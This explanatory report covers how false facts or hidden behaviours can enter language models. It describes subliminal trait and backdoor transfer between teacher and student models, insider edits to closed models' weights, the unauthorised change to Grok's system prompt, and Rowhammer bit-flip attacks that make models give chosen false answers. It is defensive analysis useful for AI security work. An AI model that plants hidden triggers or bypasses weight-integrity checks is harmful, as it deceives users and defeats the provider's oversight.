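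4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Training on lists written by a teacher model reliably passed the teacher's preference to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so this can happen in closed models. But the teacher and student had to come from the same base model. Lists written by GPT-4.1 did not pass the preference on to a Qwen model.

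A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change δ. For an input x, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying this by δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

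δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

The result can't be negative, so whatever x is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would no longer hold.

### How far hidden signals travel

The effect can pass on more than a fondness for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of these prompts and never for prompts with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, but a student from a different model family didn't improve.

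A crawler collects text without the teacher's probabilities, and text alone often transferred behaviors poorly. The French backdoor took 90,000 lists of numbers to transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. With only the written numbers, it took 4.5 million lists, and the student still answered in French at most 17% of the time. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, did not transfer through text at all.

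Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished if the system prompt changed between training and testing. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. This disagreement matters for closed models because a provider would normally update every weight when training its main model.

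Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models that didn't share starting weights. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every comparison model to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain when it was.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
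| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the effect was rare and small without one. Ordinary prose may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. Prose can also convey such feelings through its choice of words and topics, which lists of numbers can't.

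### Would an edited fact pass to a student?

No published study appears to have edited a fact into a teacher's weights and then tested whether a student learned it from text on other subjects. Based on the calculation above, a clean edit would probably be hard to pass on this way. In that calculation, δ is the edit and Jδ is the change it makes to the model's output on x. ROME is designed to keep that change close to zero unless x mentions the edited subject, so if x is a list of numbers, Jδ should be tiny and the student has almost nothing to learn from. A clumsy edit that also changed many unrelated answers would give the student more to learn from, but the student could learn those side effects without learning the fact.

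Related experiments have had mixed results. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student model memorised only 18 of 1,955 passages that its teacher had memorised and a comparison model had not. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) used random data, which has no pattern to learn, and their students could sometimes recover all the items that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which a web page doesn't contain.

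It is also unclear whether a hidden signal could carry a definite claim. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students picked up the teacher's animal, but mostly not whether the teacher loved or hated it. By analogy, a student of the edited model might associate vaccines with microchips without stating that vaccines contain them. However, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes students that could explain a teacher's hidden quirk in specific terms, even after the researchers had filtered out overt examples of it.

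*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes giving a teacher model a new fact in its prompt and training a student to answer the same way without that prompt. On 34 facts, this worked about as well as the editing method ROME. The experiment shows that a fact can move from one model's prompt into another's weights, but it doesn't test distillation from an edited model, because the teacher's weights were unchanged.

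Hidden transfer is most plausible when a company has built its closed model on open weights. If the company started from Qwen and then trained on text from an edited copy of the same Qwen model, the two models would share a base. An edited Llama shares no base with Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, as far as anyone outside those companies knows. It is more likely to affect them through false statements it writes openly, if those enter their training data. A provider that suspects a particular claim can search its training data for such statements.

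## Changing a closed model's weights from inside

Someone who can write to the weights behind a public chatbot could insert a false claim directly, without needing a crawler to collect it or a training run to absorb it. This is the only way a ROME-style edit could reach everyone who uses a closed model. The person could be an employee, as Youssef and colleagues point out, an intruder using an employee's account, or someone acting on the provider's own orders.

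Unlike an outsider, an insider with full access can read the activations and gradients that ROME needs, apply the edit, and test the edited model before anyone else sees it. If she knows which tests the company runs before a release, she can run those too. With enough computing time, she could instead fine-tune the model on generated documents, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. But she still has to get the altered weights past her colleagues and into the live service.

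### Between a weight file and a live service

In outline, a provider stores a master copy of the finished weights, tests it, copies it to many servers and loads it into their memory. An unauthorised edit would have to get past several safeguards in this process.

Access control limits who can change the weight file. This should be easier than limiting who can use it, because nobody needs to alter a finished model. An improved version can be saved as a new file and approved separately.

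Companies can also require a second person to approve a change, which stops a lone employee if the reviewer checks it properly. But while a reviewer can read a changed line of code and judge what it does, she can't tell from the numbers in a changed weight matrix that the model now gives a false answer about vaccines.

Release tests are a weaker barrier. In the experiments on small models, a single edit barely changed scores on general benchmarks, so an edited model would probably pass unless a test covered the edited fact or something else the edit had disturbed.

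The most reliable safeguard is probably an integrity check, in which each server compares the hash of its weight file with a recorded one. The check fails if someone alters the weights or the training data before the company records the hash, because the hash is then taken from the altered model. It also fails if the same person can replace both the weight file and the recorded hash.

How many users an edit affects depends on which copy of the weights the person changes. A change to the master copy would affect everyone once the servers loaded it. A change to one server's copy would affect only the requests sent to that server, so a user might get "microchips" on one try and "antigens" on the next. Either edit would normally disappear when the provider replaced the model, unless the new model was trained from the altered weights.

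None of these safeguards restrains the provider itself. A company that wants its model to state something false can train it to do so and approve the result, and customers would see only the answers.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

In the nearest documented case, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, but not its weights, in the early hours of May 14, 2025. The Decoder (2025) reports that the change led Grok to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Users noticed because the statements appeared in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The problem lasted a few hours.

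xAI called the change unauthorised. Its statement, quoted by IT-Online, describes an edit that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Afterwards xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. heise online points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had got such extensive access. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

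So one or a few people could apparently change a commercial chatbot's answers to its users, in violation of the company's rules. It is unknown whether the same people could have changed Grok's weights. A prompt is a short text that staff revise often, so a company may guard it less closely than a weight file.

A weight edit would also be harder to notice. People noticed the prompt change because it brought South Africa into conversations about other things. A precise edit about vaccines would show up mainly when someone asked about vaccines. Youssef and colleagues argue that users who spot a false answer tend to attribute it to the model's ordinary mistakes.

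Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights the way they can read published prompts. Even if xAI released the weights, nobody could find a false fact by reading them. The company could publish a hash of the weights file, but customers couldn't check that its servers were running that file.

ByteDance's dismissed intern got closer to the weights, though the company said they were not those of a commercial model. If someone altered a commercial model's weights, the public would probably learn of it only if the provider disclosed it, so the absence of a public report would be weak evidence that it had never happened.

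### Protecting weights from theft and from alteration

Much of the work on securing weights is about theft. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
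| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND analyzes only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that a model's integrity also matters, but leaves it out of scope. The concern about theft was reasonable, since at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

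Some defences against theft don't protect against editing, because an attacker can edit a model without copying its weights out. A thief has to copy out the whole model, and a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. RAND notes that this size makes theft easier to monitor, and its fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

A limit on outgoing data would not catch an edit, because an edit is incoming data. Edits are also very small. In LLaMA 7B, a ROME edit consists of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 11,008, or 15,104 numbers in all. At two bytes each, they take up about 30 kilobytes.

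Encryption has a similar gap, because it stops someone who copies the stored file from reading it, but not someone with permission to decrypt the weights and save them again from saving a changed version. Recovering from an edit is easier than recovering from a theft, though, since a provider can't recall a stolen copy. It can restore a clean copy of the model after an edit if it has one and knows that something is wrong.

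Other measures help against both. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2, where the security measures are not designed to stop them. At level 3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights and requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions. It also adds an insider-threat programme, continuous monitoring, and frequent comparisons of its systems with a trusted baseline. These comparisons come closest to an integrity check, but they cover system configuration, so a company would still have to apply the same idea to the weights.

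RAND suggested these levels and stresses that they are not a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the highest level into a standard for AI data centres. Companies' own safety policies were slower to address editing. Youssef and colleagues complained in 2025 that Anthropic's policy and the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute focused on risks inherent in a model and neglected those that editing adds.

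### Legal duties in the European Union

Youssef and colleagues single out Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act as addressing malicious alteration. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and an employee with permission to handle the weights may not count as an unauthorised third party.

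Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. The code is mainly about unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. An intruder's edit clearly involves unauthorised access, but it is less clear whether any of these categories covers an edit by an engineer whose job includes changing the weights.

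### Flipping bits in a graphics processor's memory

An attacker may be able to alter weights without permission to write to them. A running model's weights sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where each bit is stored as an electric charge in a tiny cell. Rowhammer attacks read one row of cells over and over, which can disturb the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. These attacks were known for a decade on ordinary computer memory before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar carried one out on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, in *GPUHammer* (2025).

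They found only eight bits that would flip, but one was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, and ten give a fraction f between 0 and 1. For ordinary values, the size of the weight is

(1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵.

A weight of 0.01 has an exponent e of 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11000, or 24, which multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 655. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the original weight by less than 0.1%.

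The researchers saw the same contrast when they tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two flips changed the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80% to about 0.1%. The other two changed the fraction and had almost no effect. They moved the model to random positions in memory and kept the most damaging of 50 attempts, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

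This attack required the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, with error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit in a block and detect two. NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in tests on the A6000.

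A year later, that advice was no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the first attack. With error correction off, the worst of four workstation cards had about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Some blocks had two flipped bits, which the card could detect but not repair, and a few had three, which it could change to a wrong value without warning while trying to repair them.

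With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. It also let an ordinary program take control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports this takeover on all four cards, but the researchers could switch on error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the others from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option.

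NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with a setting that restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share cards, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. Many data-centre cards use a different type of memory, HBM, and neither Toronto study produced any bit flips on the HBM cards it tested. A stronger attack might still succeed on them.

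### From random damage to a chosen fact

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) went well beyond ruining a classifier and came much closer to making a model give one chosen false answer, by working out which bits to flip. It tested three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion weights on two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. At each step, a program used gradients to find 100 promising bits, then picked the one that best raised the probability of the false answer without harming performance on other text.

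Between 3 and 14 flips were enough to make the models give both false answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, named William Henry Harrison as the first president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. Plausible answers were easier to insert, as with other kinds of editing. Making the same model answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and did more damage.

The targeted bit flips probably damaged many facts besides the two they were meant to change, although Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as small. In their comparison, Llama-3.1-8B answered 36% of general-knowledge questions correctly after the attack, but 61% after an older attack that flipped 50 bits to remove the model's refusals.

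Flipping the chosen bits in real memory is also difficult. Even on the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, only about one bit in 20,000 could flip, so an attacker would have to get the right parts of the model stored in cells that can flip. Guo and colleagues did their Rowhammer work on ordinary computer memory, where this technique is better developed. Their main test machine had 8 gigabytes in total, roughly what the smallest of their models needs even when compressed, so it probably did not run a whole model while they attacked it.

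For a closed model, the attacker would also need a copy of the weights to calculate which bits to flip, so stealing the weights could help an attacker alter them if she could also run programs on the provider's hardware. But an attacker who used GPUThor to take over a server would have little need for precise bit flips, because control of the machine might let her overwrite the weights directly. A check on the stored file would miss a change made only in memory, though reloading the model would undo it.

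Both attacks begin with a program running on the same hardware as the model. An employee or someone who rents part of a shared GPU can run one, but a customer who only sends text to a chatbot can't.
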